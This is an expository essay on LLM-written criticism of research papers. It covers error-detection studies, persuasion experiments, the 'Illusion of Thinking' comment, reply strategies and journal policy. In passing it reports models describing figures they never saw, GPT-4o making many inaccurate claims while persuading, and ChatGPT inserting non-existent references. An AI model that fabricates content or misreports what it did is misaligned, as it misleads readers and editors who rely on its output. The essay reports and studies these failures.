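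The LLMs also did checks that people tend to skip. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's equations with its code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had used. The scientist who judged this criticism was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

### Real errors in published papers

The best evidence that LLM criticism can help science comes from Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues' *To Err Is Human* (2025). They used GPT-5 to look for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 papers from three leading machine learning venues, then used it again to remove suspected false alarms. This cost less than $0.50 per paper and flagged an average of 4.7 errors in each.

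The researchers then checked all 316 flagged errors in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Precision is the share of flagged errors that are real. At this rate, 1,000 flagged errors would include

1,000 × (1 − 0.832) = 168 false alarms.

About 272 of the 1,000 flags would identify substantive errors, meaning ones that could change a result or seriously mislead a reader. Another 560 would identify real but minor errors. At ten minutes per flag, checking all of them would take 167 hours, including 28 spent on false alarms. That is about 37 minutes for each substantive error, which seems a good use of time.

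The figure of 168 is approximate, since with a sample of 316, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 130 to 210. All 60 papers contained at least one error that the checker had flagged as substantive, so its precision might differ on other papers. The people who confirmed the errors had also built the checker.

Some of the errors were serious. One paper on optimal control, which had passed peer review for ICLR 2020, contained a mistake in probability theory that invalidated three of its four main theoretical results. Many of the false alarms had trivial causes. In one case, the software that converted the PDF to text dropped a square root sign, so the checker reported a correct formula as wrong. A person can see this in seconds by looking at the original page.

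The checker flagged at least one error in 99.2% of the papers. Even allowing for false alarms, most published papers in this field probably contain some mistake, so a critic can truthfully say that almost any of them has errors. A list of real errors therefore doesn't show that a paper is unusually bad, and the editor still has to judge whether any of the errors affects a conclusion.

### Errors planted on purpose

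Precision, the share of criticisms that are correct, matters to someone deciding whether to believe a criticism. When an LLM finds no errors in a paper, the user needs to know the LLM's recall, the share of a paper's errors that it finds. Researchers can measure recall by planting errors in papers. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90, and their checker found 60% of them.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how one study calculated its main measure. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the final 100, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the eleven systems caught 93. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions, including the removal of a statement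 that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions.

Litvak did not measure false positives, so nobody knows how many of the systems' other comments were correct. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about seven for every planted error it caught. The eleven systems together made 3,641. Even if half of these were duplicates, an author would have to read about 180 comments per paper to benefit from the pooled score of 93.

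*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reported much worse results from a test with 145 errors planted in 55 machine learning papers. Each error contradicted something else in the paper. For example, an abstract might give a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results section gave 2.25. The two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the numbers and figures. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

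| Study | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Yoon and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro | Precision | 82% to 86% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5 with a second check | Precision | 83% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5 with a second check | Recall | 60% |
| Litvak | Eleven systems, including GPT-5.5 | Recall | 30% to 71% |
| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Pixtral-Large | Recall | 12% to 22% |

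Precision and recall measure different things, so the results for one can't contradict the results for the other. A reviewer who names only the five faults they are most certain of will have high precision and may still miss most of the errors.

Litvak and Alharbi both measured recall, so the gap between their results needs another explanation. Alharbi's errors should have been easier to find, because the evidence against them was still in the paper, while Litvak's deletions left nothing visible. The choice of models probably explains most of the gap. Alharbi used open-weight models that were more than eighteen months old by the time the audit appeared in August 2026, so its results are weak evidence about current systems. The instructions also made a difference, since adding a request to cross-check nearly doubled the number of errors found.

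Older benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. In *FLAWS* (late 2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues planted errors that undermined papers' central claims. GPT-5, the best model they tested, located 39.1% of them when allowed ten guesses per paper. Litvak ran GPT-5.5 in June 2026, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

These studies also tested LLMs that had the full paper and careful instructions. A letter writer who pastes an abstract into a chatbot will probably get worse criticism. Even at a precision of 85%, a letter that makes nine independent points has a 23% chance of being right about all of them (0.85⁹). A letter that long will therefore probably contain a mistake, but one mistake doesn't show that the other eight points are wrong.

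### Criticism from the appendix

Newer models read the whole paper, and this has changed what they criticise. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, had two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) review recent machine learning papers with appendices of at least 15 pages. In these models' reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2027, 62% of the weaknesses drew on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from 2020 to 2023 and less than 30% in reviews by the older GPT-5.

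The human figure has since risen to 27.6% in the ICLR 2027 reviews, which reviewers wrote after the newest models came out. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that reviewers are copying points from LLMs.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the models give every line of a paper equal weight. This fits the numbers well, because if a paper has ten pages of main text and 15 of appendix, a reader who spread their attention evenly would find about 60% of the faults in the appendix. Human reviewers concentrate on the first five pages, where the authors explain what they are trying to do and why.

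The researchers did not check whether the criticisms were correct or important. LLMs and humans both rarely addressed a paper's core idea when they criticised the appendix (1.4% of the LLMs' appendix criticisms and 1.7% of the human ones), although the researchers argue that this is true of LLMs and not humans. The largest difference was in presentation, which accounted for 32% of the human criticisms and 2% of the LLMs'. Humans often complained that authors had hidden essential material in the appendix.

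Fewer than a quarter of the LLMs' appendix criticisms relied on the appendix alone. The others combined it with the main text, often by comparing the two. One review pointed to an equation in the main text that multiplied a term by T, while the appendix gave the multiplier as 1.0. The mismatch might be a typo, or the reported results might have come from a different method than the one the paper describes, and one question to the authors would settle it. A request for more random seeds in a minor experiment on page 25 can wait, unless the critic can name a claim in the main text that depends on that experiment.

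### Why weak criticism persuades

Length makes criticism look better, even to experts. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference, and padded them without adding anything useful, for example by repeating the summary and copying in the submission's abstract. This increased the average length from 268 to 755 words. They randomly assigned 458 of the conference's reviewers and meta-reviewers (the people who oversee reviewers) to rate either an original or a padded review.

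The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale of overall quality. On five-point scales, they scored 0.83 higher for coverage and 0.31 higher for how well they supported their points, although the padding contained no new evidence. Meta-reviewers, whose job resembles an editor's, gave the padded reviews 0.39 points more overall.

Authors have a different bias, against reviews that recommend rejecting their papers. In a separate part of the study, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated these reviews 1.4 points lower than reviews recommending acceptance, even after controlling for length and quality. So authors may dismiss a sound criticism that threatens their paper, and an editor may take a long, weak one too seriously.

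LLM criticism also tends to look well argued. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, compared human and LLM reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The LLMs more often set out their criticism as a formal argument, with a claim, evidence and reasoning, while the humans more often identified higher-order weaknesses, such as a problem with the paper's contribution or framing. A minor point from an LLM may therefore be better argued than a major point from a human.

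Making more claims seems to be persuasive in itself. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had LLMs try to change opinions on political issues in experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points on average, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

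The facts were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The listener therefore heard at least 15 accurate claims and nine inaccurate ones, instead of about eight and two. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. They appear to be a side effect of making so many claims.

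A later study supports the idea that volume matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that LLMs persuaded people better than elite debaters, including four world champions. The advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers made the LLM write at human speed and length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Listeners were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had made things up.

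### How far this applies to experts

An editor can check the criticism in a letter to a journal against the paper, whereas the policy questions in a political conversation often have no correct answer to look up. A letter is also fixed, so it can't be adapted to the reader's doubts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, so a letter probably has a smaller effect than a conversation. Most of the persuasion also wore off in the later study, where an average effect of 12.9 points fell to 1.9 within five to ten months, but an editor usually decides about a letter long before then.

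Knowledge gives some protection. The LLMs' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But the participants were members of the public, and even a well-informed voter doesn't have a statistician's kind of expertise.

Studies of doctors are closer to the situation of an editor or author. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The researchers had first shown them ten correct suggestions to build trust. An editor has less reason to trust a letter from a stranger, so the effect would probably be weaker.

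Experience helps less when people don't use it to check claims. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI output more as it becomes harder to verify. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts judged an LLM's answers to scholarly questions, and only one in ten checked the citations unprompted. The others found wrong citations only by chance.

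We therefore can't infer much from the political experiments about how strongly an editor will react to a long list of claims. But the padding trial tested experienced reviewers, and its results suggest that volume can influence them. An editor can remove much of the padding by writing each point as one plain sentence before judging it. These studies didn't test this method, but it takes only a few minutes, and a point that can't be stated in one sentence is often too vague to check.

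### The comment on "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which are LLMs that work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers gave reasoning models and ordinary LLMs increasingly hard puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. In River Crossing, the player takes several pairs of people across a river in a small boat, with rules about who can be left together. Ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on the hardest. The researchers concluded that reasoning models had a fundamental limitation.

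Within days, a rebuttal appeared on arXiv. The first version of *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) listed "C. Opus", the LLM Claude Opus, as an author alongside Alex Lawsen. In the acknowledgements, Lawsen credited Claude with most of the writing. The comment's three main objections varied a lot in quality.

One objection correctly pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't all get across in a boat that holds three people, but the Apple researchers had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. The objection is specific, anyone can check it, and it invalidates those scores. It has only a limited effect on the Apple paper's conclusion, because the researchers also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. In a contribution statement added to the revised version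 of *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) took credit for noticing the mistake, so the best objection in the comment apparently came from its human author.

Another objection was that the Tower of Hanoi tests required longer answers than the models could write. The comment initially said that the tests "systematically exceed" the output limits at the points where the models failed. A tower of N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for 15. If each move takes about ten tokens (the short pieces of text that LLMs produce), ten disks need about 10,000 tokens and 15 need about 330,000. A model that can write 64,000 tokens has room to list the moves for 12 disks but not 13.

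The objection therefore works for the tallest towers, where no model could have written out the full answer, but it doesn't explain failures on smaller ones. The Apple researchers also reported that the models reasoned less as they approached the point of collapse, even though they had tokens left. In the revised version, Lawsen wrote only that the tests "risk exceeding" the limits.

The comment also described a small experiment in which several models wrote a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks. This shows that the models knew the method. But programs for Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, and the Apple study tested a different task, carrying out thousands of moves without a mistake.

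Other critics asked more directly whether that difference matters, which is a fair question. The Decoder quotes the researcher Lawrence Chan, who asked why people should judge an LLM on its own when even ordinary chatbots can run code. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* points out that researchers had argued about the limits of LLMs for years, so one more paper should not change anyone's mind very much. These objections are about what the results mean, and they would hold even if every puzzle had been solvable.

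The comment spread quickly. On 13 June, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World presented it as a serious rebuttal in *Did Apple researchers overstate "The Illusion of Thinking" in reasoning models* (2025), and guessed that "C. Opus" might be Claude. The post quoted the comment's original conclusion, that the Apple results showed only that models cannot write more than their limits allow. A later version of the comment replaced this with the much weaker statement that models have "some awareness of their own context limits", but people who had read only the blog post would not have known about the change.

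Lawsen had meant the comment as a joke. According to The Decoder, Lawsen described it as full of errors and was surprised that so many people took it seriously. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying that a researcher in the field regularly had to review conference submissions of about this quality. Lawsen realised that what was meant as obvious satire was "indistinguishable from what many people are aiming to pass off as legit". The revised version no longer listed Claude as an author, because arXiv's policies do not allow it.

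The correct objection probably helped the weaker ones to spread. A reader who checked the River Crossing puzzles would have found that the comment was right about them, and might then have trusted its claim about output limits. This is a reasonable way to judge a careful human critic, since someone who gets one difficult point right has probably taken care over the others. It is less reliable when a person supplies one good observation and an LLM writes the rest, because care over one point is then little evidence of care over the others.

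## Deciding whether and how to reply

A criticism that has passed screening is often only partly right, like the comment on *The Illusion of Thinking*. Its target has four main choices:

- give no reply;
- write a short factual reply, which answers the main point in a paragraph and says where the evidence is;
- write a full reply, which takes each point in turn and may need new analysis;
- correct the paper.

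The Apple researchers, for example, could have used a short reply to concede that some River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable and point to the solvable one that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which sets standards for its member journals, also includes the option of a follow-up article written jointly by critics and authors in its flowchart *Handling of post-publication critiques* (2021).

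### When a reply is worth the time

A reply is worth writing when

P × H > C,

where P is the chance that the criticism is right or that readers will believe it anyway, H is the harm of leaving it unanswered, and C is the cost of replying. If r is the chance that the criticism is right, and b is the chance that readers will believe it if it is wrong, then P = r + (1 − r) × b.

Suppose a journal is about to print a letter criticizing a minor analysis in a clinical trial. The trial investigators think the letter has a 10% chance of being right, and a 20% chance of convincing readers if it is wrong, so P is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. They would give up 20 hours of work to avoid the harm, so H is 20 hours and P × H is 5.6 hours. A short reply takes one hour and a full reply takes eight, so only the short one is worth writing.

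A reply rarely removes all the harm. The table shows what a short reply and a full reply each gain after subtracting the time they take, assuming the short reply removes 70% of the harm and the full reply 90%. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Criticism | P | H (hours) | Gain from a short reply | Gain from a full reply | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed letter about a minor analysis | 0.28 | 20 | 2.9 | −3.0 | Short reply |
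| Printed letter about a dose that hospitals use | 0.28 | 200 | 38.2 | 42.4 | Full reply |
| Vague comment on a preprint | 0.03 | 20 | −0.6 | −7.5 | No reply |

With these assumptions, a full reply to a printed letter is better than a short one only if the harm exceeds 125 hours. An annoyed author can easily overestimate the harm, so it helps to write down an estimate before starting the reply.

Authors can also underestimate H by counting only the harm to themselves, when it has to include harm to readers and anyone who relies on them. If the dose in the paper is wrong, patients suffer most of the harm, and an author who ignored them might decide not to answer an obscure critic.

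Before replying, the authors should find out whether the criticism is right, if they can do so quickly. If it's wrong, P in the first example falls from 0.28 to 0.2, and the short reply is still worth an hour. If it's right, P rises to 1, but a rebuttal can't remove the harm because the mistake is still in the paper, so the authors need to correct the paper.

A serious mistake may call for a retraction, which is the editor's decision. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026), COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, explains that editors judge whether a paper is credible, while the authors' institution judges whether anyone is to blame. An editor who is confident that a paper is unreliable should not wait for the institution to finish investigating. The retraction notice can name the person who raised the problem, with their permission, so a critic can get some credit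 without publishing a letter. A critic reporting a possible integrity problem also does not have to meet the journal's deadline for letters, as COPE advised in *Is there a time limit for submitting a critique*.

### What silence tells readers

Readers learn nothing about a critique from a bystander's silence, but they may suspect that authors who ignore it have no answer. How reasonable this suspicion is depends on how often authors reply in the channel where the critique appeared.

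Suppose a journal asks for replies, and 90% of authors who have a good answer reply, compared with 30% of those who don't. Silence then multiplies the odds that the authors have no good answer by 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. On PubPeer, authors rarely reply. If 5% of those with a good answer reply and 3% of those without, silence multiplies the odds by only 0.97 / 0.95, or about 1.02. An author can therefore ignore most PubPeer comments and give readers almost no reason for suspicion, although the paper still needs correcting if a comment is right.

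LLMs could weaken this evidence. At the journal in the example, authors with a good answer used to be three times as likely to reply as authors without one (0.9 / 0.3). If authors without one can produce a respectable reply in five minutes, and 90% of them do, then readers can't learn anything from whether authors replied and have to read the reply and check it.

When a critic sends a long list of criticisms, readers may take silence about any one of them as a concession. An author facing nine points can answer the three that would change a conclusion if true, and explain in one sentence why the other six would not. This is quicker than writing nine rebuttals and more useful to readers.

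Editors are less free than authors to stay silent. Participants in a COPE discussion, summarised in *Complaints about integrity in published research* (2022), thought that editors should always respond to a complainant but need not answer every message. When a critic on social media or a site such as PubPeer persists with vague claims, COPE advises journals to say politely that they cannot pursue the matter and then stop responding. Authors could do much the same by asking once which table or passage is wrong.

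### Printing every letter with a reply

Pandey wants every journal to adopt a "Right of Simultaneous Reply" and publish a critical letter only alongside a response from the original authors. Readers would then see both sides at once, which matters because many who read a letter will never come back three months later to look for the reply.

Pandey also expects the rule to deter opportunists, because they would know that experts would expose a generic critique. This seems doubtful. A writer who wants a line on a CV gets it even if the authors refute the letter, and their reply will normally cite the letter. The rule would deter such writers only if the editor read the reply before accepting the letter, and rejected letters that the replies refuted.

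The larger problem is that the rule would take up more of authors' time. Pandey proposes that critics enter the target paper's identifier when they upload a letter, and that the submission system then automatically invite the paper's authors to respond. Authors would therefore be invited to answer even the letters an editor would have rejected. In the earlier burden example, if authors replied to all hundred letters instead of half, the letters would take 333 hours of other people's time instead of 183. Anyone with an LLM could take up three hours of an author's time with each letter they submitted.

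If a letter can appear only with a reply, authors who don't want it to appear can also delay it by replying slowly. Others might be slow for honest reasons, such as a colleague on leave, but either way readers would go on using the uncorrected paper in the meantime.

COPE avoids both problems by changing the order of the steps. The editor first checks that the critique addresses the substance of the article and has evidence, and asks the critic for support if it has none. Trivial or incorrect critiques go no further. The editor sends a valid critique to the authors with a deadline, and tells them that the journal will publish it whether or not they respond. If they don't, a note can explain why there is no reply. Ideally the journal publishes the critique and the reply together, but the authors cannot delay the critique's publication.

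Screening a critique before inviting a reply is better than inviting one automatically, but it depends on the editor recognising an invalid critique without the authors' help. In a difficult case, the editor could ask the authors one question, such as whether the analysis already corrected for a known bias, before requesting a full reply. Publishing the critique and reply together gives the authors the last word, and COPE suggests that editors consider sending the reply for peer review too.

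The flowchart dates from September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and cites COPE's Core Practices, which COPE retired in 2024. In July 2026, COPE introduced Core Principles and a new Code of Conduct for its members. When The Scholarly Kitchen asked why the code has no separate provision on AI, Ridgway replied that the tools change so fast that specific references might be out of date on publication, and that journals differ in how open they are to AI. An editor who receives forty machine-written letters therefore has general principles, such as transparency and accountability, and a procedure designed for letters that arrive one at a time.

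### Telling scrutiny from harassment

Some criticism is part of a campaign to wear a researcher down. In the 2016 *Nature* article "Don't let transparency damage science", Stephan Lewandowsky and Dorothy Bishop listed "red flags" to help recognise it, some for researchers and some for their critics. The flags for critics included personal attacks and the use of anonymous or fake accounts. They also argued that everyone who takes part in post-publication review should identify themselves, and that critics who reanalyse data should publish their plans in advance.

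Lewandowsky gave the reasoning in *Transparency and Scrutiny vs. Harassment and Intimidation*, a post on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World. The flags were meant for triage, and Lewandowsky did not regard them as definite criteria. The same rules should apply to both sides, so if researchers must disclose their funding, people who request their data should too. Lewandowsky accepted that motives should not normally matter, because other scholars can find and correct the flaws in a biased reanalysis. But the public rarely demands action while scientists seem to disagree, and tobacco companies exploited this for years by manufacturing doubt. A critique can therefore do a lot of harm even if every expert rejects it.

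This danger is real, and it means that some wrong critiques need a prompt answer, but it doesn't help anyone find out which critiques are wrong.

The statistician Andrew Gelman liked much of the article but objected, in *Will transparency damage science?* (2016), to making critics identify themselves. He gave the example of miscalculated test statistics in a psychologist's work. Once somebody has pointed out the errors, anyone can redo the calculation, so it doesn't matter who found them. Gelman accepted the flag about personal attacks and fake accounts, as long as it also applied to researchers who use them to defend their own work.

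Readers of Gelman's blog disagreed about whether anyone can ignore who is making a claim. One pointed out that mathematicians receive a stream of "proofs" from cranks and need some sort of filter. Another replied that people should filter by the claim and the individual's record, not by profession. This commenter calculated that 330 randomly chosen engineers would all have to talk nonsense about biology before we could be 99% sure that fewer than 1% of engineers had anything useful to say about it. The commenter suspected that people usually dismiss engineers after encountering three or four on a climate blog.

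Pearce, Hartley and Nerlich, who study science and the public, criticised the evidence behind the flags. In their *Nature* reply, *Transparency much more complex*, they called the article's approach "simplistic and lacking a firm evidence base". They argued that relying on testimonials from a narrow range of invited scientists had biased the analysis, because it disregarded the complexities of openness and transparency. In *Reviewing the evidence on transparency in science* (2016), they also noted that the article had caused some consternation among science bloggers.

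Lewandowsky and Bishop wrote that people who object to science because it challenges their beliefs or interests "are rarely committed to informed debate". In MEAction's *PACE*, a patient objects to that sentence and describes living with a disease that has no generally accepted cause and more proposed treatments than patients or their doctors can keep track of. Patients always have an interest in research on their own disease, so anyone who distrusts critics with an interest in the research will distrust every patient.

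PACE was a large trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), including cognitive behavioural therapy and graded exercise. The dispute over its data went to court. McGrath (2016), a patient, argued in *PACE trial shows why medicine needs patients to scrutinise studies* that many patients have the skills to assess research, and that researchers should engage with all reasonable criticism, whoever makes it.

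Some criticism of PACE was specific and could be checked. Wilshire and Kindlon's *Response* summarises their case that the researchers departed from the trial's registered protocol, and that the evidence for both treatments is weak under the outcomes and analyses originally planned. Three of the trial's researchers rejected this and maintained that their conclusions were robust. Readers can compare the protocol with the published analysis without knowing whether the critics are patients, how angry they are or how long they have been complaining. A researcher who had screened critics by red flags might never have checked the protocol.

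Signs based on behaviour are safer because they don't depend on who the critic is. The UK Research Integrity Office's *Vexatious, Malicious and Frivolous Complaints* (2023) lists abusive language, unreasonably persistent emails or calls, and an unreasonable refusal to accept the outcome of an investigation. COPE's *Addressing ethics complaints from complainants who submit multiple issues* (2015) describes people who repeatedly alleged plagiarism on the evidence of stock phrases such as "has been proven to". COPE also warns that a series of complaints from one person can be well founded, in which case the journal should investigate them. Lewandowsky, Mann and colleagues, in *Science and the Public*, offer guidelines for both sides, including advice for the public on how to criticise research without seeming to harass anyone.

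Even an abusive email can contain a correct calculation. An editor can copy out the calculation, have someone check it, and pass the rest of the correspondence to a colleague who answers once a month. The critic's behaviour then affects how the journal deals with them but not whether it corrects the paper.

None of these signs would identify much mass-produced criticism. A letter written by an LLM is usually polite, sent only once and signed with a real person's name. The physician who wrote 84 letters in a year may never have sent two to the same author.

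### Replies written by machine

Authors can use LLMs too, and conference review gives them a strong reason to. At conferences such as ICLR, they answer their reviewers in a short discussion period before the organisers decide which papers to accept. Gusev's figures imply that three reviews of an average ICLR 2027 paper raised about 19 different problems. An LLM can draft 19 courteous answers in minutes. If each answer takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes more than an hour and a half.

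Some answers are much easier to check than others. A reader can confirm in seconds an answer like "The comparison is in the third row of the results table." No one can check a promise to clarify the matter in the final version before the decision is made, and an LLM can produce one for any criticism. An LLM also has no information about why the authors left out a dataset, so it may give a plausible but wrong reason. The authors can avoid this by writing down the facts for each answer themselves and using the LLM only for the wording.

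Journals are beginning to restrict AI-generated letters. RheumNow (2026) reports that *JAMA* has updated its guidance to tell authors not to use AI to generate letters to the editor or online comments. It would make sense to hold authors' replies to the same standard, since letting only one side use an LLM favours that side.

In November 2025, an article criticising post-publication review showed how badly such help can go wrong. In *An expert criticism on post-publication peer review platforms*, published in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences*, Tsatsakis, Sarigiannis and colleagues used PubPeer as their case. They argued that people can exploit such platforms to undermine colleagues or suppress differing views. They also described a growing "hyper-skepticism" that focuses on doubt instead of understanding, and called for more transparency and better protection for good-faith debate.

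According to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025), five of the flagged paper's 17 references do not seem to exist. One was a supposed *Nature* article by Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch. Three more had wrong links or identifiers, and another was to a retracted paper. The identifier given for an article by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis led to a study of bone death in rabbits' hips.

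The last author, Mohammad Abdollahi, is also the journal's editor-in-chief. He told Retraction Watch that two of the authors had used ChatGPT at the end to check the references for mistakes, and that this had caused the problems. The article's acknowledgements mentioned an AI tool only for "partial language editing". The journal's software for detecting AI text had found nothing. Looking up all 17 references by hand, at two minutes each, would have taken 34 minutes.

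Commenters on PubPeer found the false references within days, and the journal added a note that it was aware of concerns. The episode is embarrassing for the authors and leaves their argument with less support than it appeared to have, but it doesn't refute the argument, because people could still be misusing PubPeer. Retraction Watch discloses that Oransky sits on the board of the PubPeer Foundation, but anyone can check whether a reference exists.

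The authors also had a personal interest in the subject. PubPeer has comments on 86 papers by Abdollahi and 18 by the first author, Aristidis Tsatsakis. Some of these comments may be trivial or wrong, and a short factual reply to such a comment would have shown that, whereas a general article about hyper-skepticism doesn't address any of them.

### When both sides write cheaply

An exchange continues as long as each side thinks another reply is worth the time it takes to write. Suppose the first reply to a letter is worth eight hours to the authors, the critic's answer is worth four hours to the critic, and the value keeps halving because fewer people read each successive reply. If a reply takes three hours to write, the authors and the critic each write one, and the exchange stops. If it takes six minutes, seven replies are worth writing. An editor who spends 20 minutes on each will then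 spend 140 minutes instead of 40, and a reader who wants to know who was right has to read the letter and seven replies.

COPE suggests that editors consider only one article from each side and tell both sides this at the start. This is a sensible default, but it would sometimes cut off the most useful part of a debate. Wilshire and Kindlon's *Response* was the third article in their exchange with the PACE researchers, after the original critique and the researchers' commentary. In it, they corrected what they saw as a misconception and addressed seven further arguments. An editor could make an exception for a further reply that contains new evidence or corrects a factual error about the other side's work, and limit it to a few hundred words.

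No editor can end a private exchange. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* describes an email that Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, received one February. The email discussed his recent paper on whether AI models could detect their own lack of consciousness, and its second paragraph said it was written by Claude Sonnet, running as an autonomous agent. Alexander Yue, a Stanford student, had built the agent in 306 lines of code and let it choose what to do. The agent also emailed researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. After Shevlin posted about the email on social media, more agents wrote to him with follow-up questions.

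This is a single anecdote about a friendly, well-informed email, so it doesn't show how much mail of this kind researchers receive. Shevlin expects such mail to become normal and is considering using an agent to filter it. Researchers can ignore an email like this more freely than a printed letter, because no reader is waiting for their answer. If the email points out a mistake, it deserves attention, but researchers can correct the paper without replying. The two other researchers did not reply to Yue's agent. Shevlin did, but the agent couldn't read the reply.

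## Checking who or what wrote a criticism

Shevlin could decide how to treat the agent's email because the agent disclosed that it was an AI. Editors rarely have such clear information about who or what wrote a criticism, and most ways of finding out either rely on the writer's honesty or sometimes lead editors to accuse the wrong person.

### Asking writers to declare AI use

Under a disclosure rule, writers report which AI tools they used and for what purpose. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* applies this principle to authors, reviewers and editors. An honest writer can comply in a minute, and an editor who learns that an LLM supplied the references knows to check them first. However, disclosure doesn't reveal AI use that a writer chooses not to report.

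The physician behind the malaria letter declared AI use on 13 of 81 published letters, according to Science's *Letters to scientific journals surge as ‘prolific debutante’ authors likely use AI*. A detector had scored these letters as machine-generated, but some of the journals may not have asked for a declaration. An editor who rejected every letter that declared AI use would still have printed 68 of them.

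He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, nearly always one that allows AI but requires disclosure. AI-written text increased as fast in these journals as in those without a policy. This is limited evidence that the policies failed, because almost all of them allow AI help with writing. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect published papers.

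Their count of disclosures is stronger evidence. Among 75,172 papers published since 2023, they found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing in the methods or acknowledgements, about one in a thousand. Two-thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with a policy. Roughly the same share of all journals have one, so the policies may not have prompted even these disclosures. The disclosure rate rose to 0.43% by early 2025, when the estimated share of AI-written text was about forty times as high.

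Asking each author directly produces more declarations, though still not many. In 2023 the JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and its sister journals, began asking all authors and reviewers about AI use. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared it for 2.7% of the 82,829 manuscripts submitted between September 2023 and May 2025. The odds of a declaration were 63% higher for letters than for research papers, perhaps because letter writers use AI more or admit it more readily. Reviewers hardly ever declared using AI. The network's guidance forbids them from using it, so a reviewer who declares it is admitting to a breach.

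He and Bu suggest that authors don't disclose their use of AI partly because they fear stricter scrutiny. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, studied submissions to ten cancer journals that require disclosure. infoDOCKET's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (2025) reports that 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024 probably contained LLM text, and that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use of AI. Editors were also less likely to send flagged papers out for review, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (2025). The flagged papers may have been weaker, but the result still gives authors who hear of it a reason not to disclose.

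A self-interested writer will disclose AI use only if

chance of being caught × penalty > fall in the chance of publication × value of publication.

Suppose a writer values a published letter at three hours of their time, disclosing AI use lowers the chance of publication by ten percentage points, and the journal catches 5% of writers who conceal it. Disclosure then reduces the writer's expected benefit by 0.1 × 3 hours, or 18 minutes, so the penalty for being caught must be equivalent to losing more than six hours to make disclosure the better choice. If writers trusted the journal not to hold disclosure against them, even a tiny penalty would be enough.

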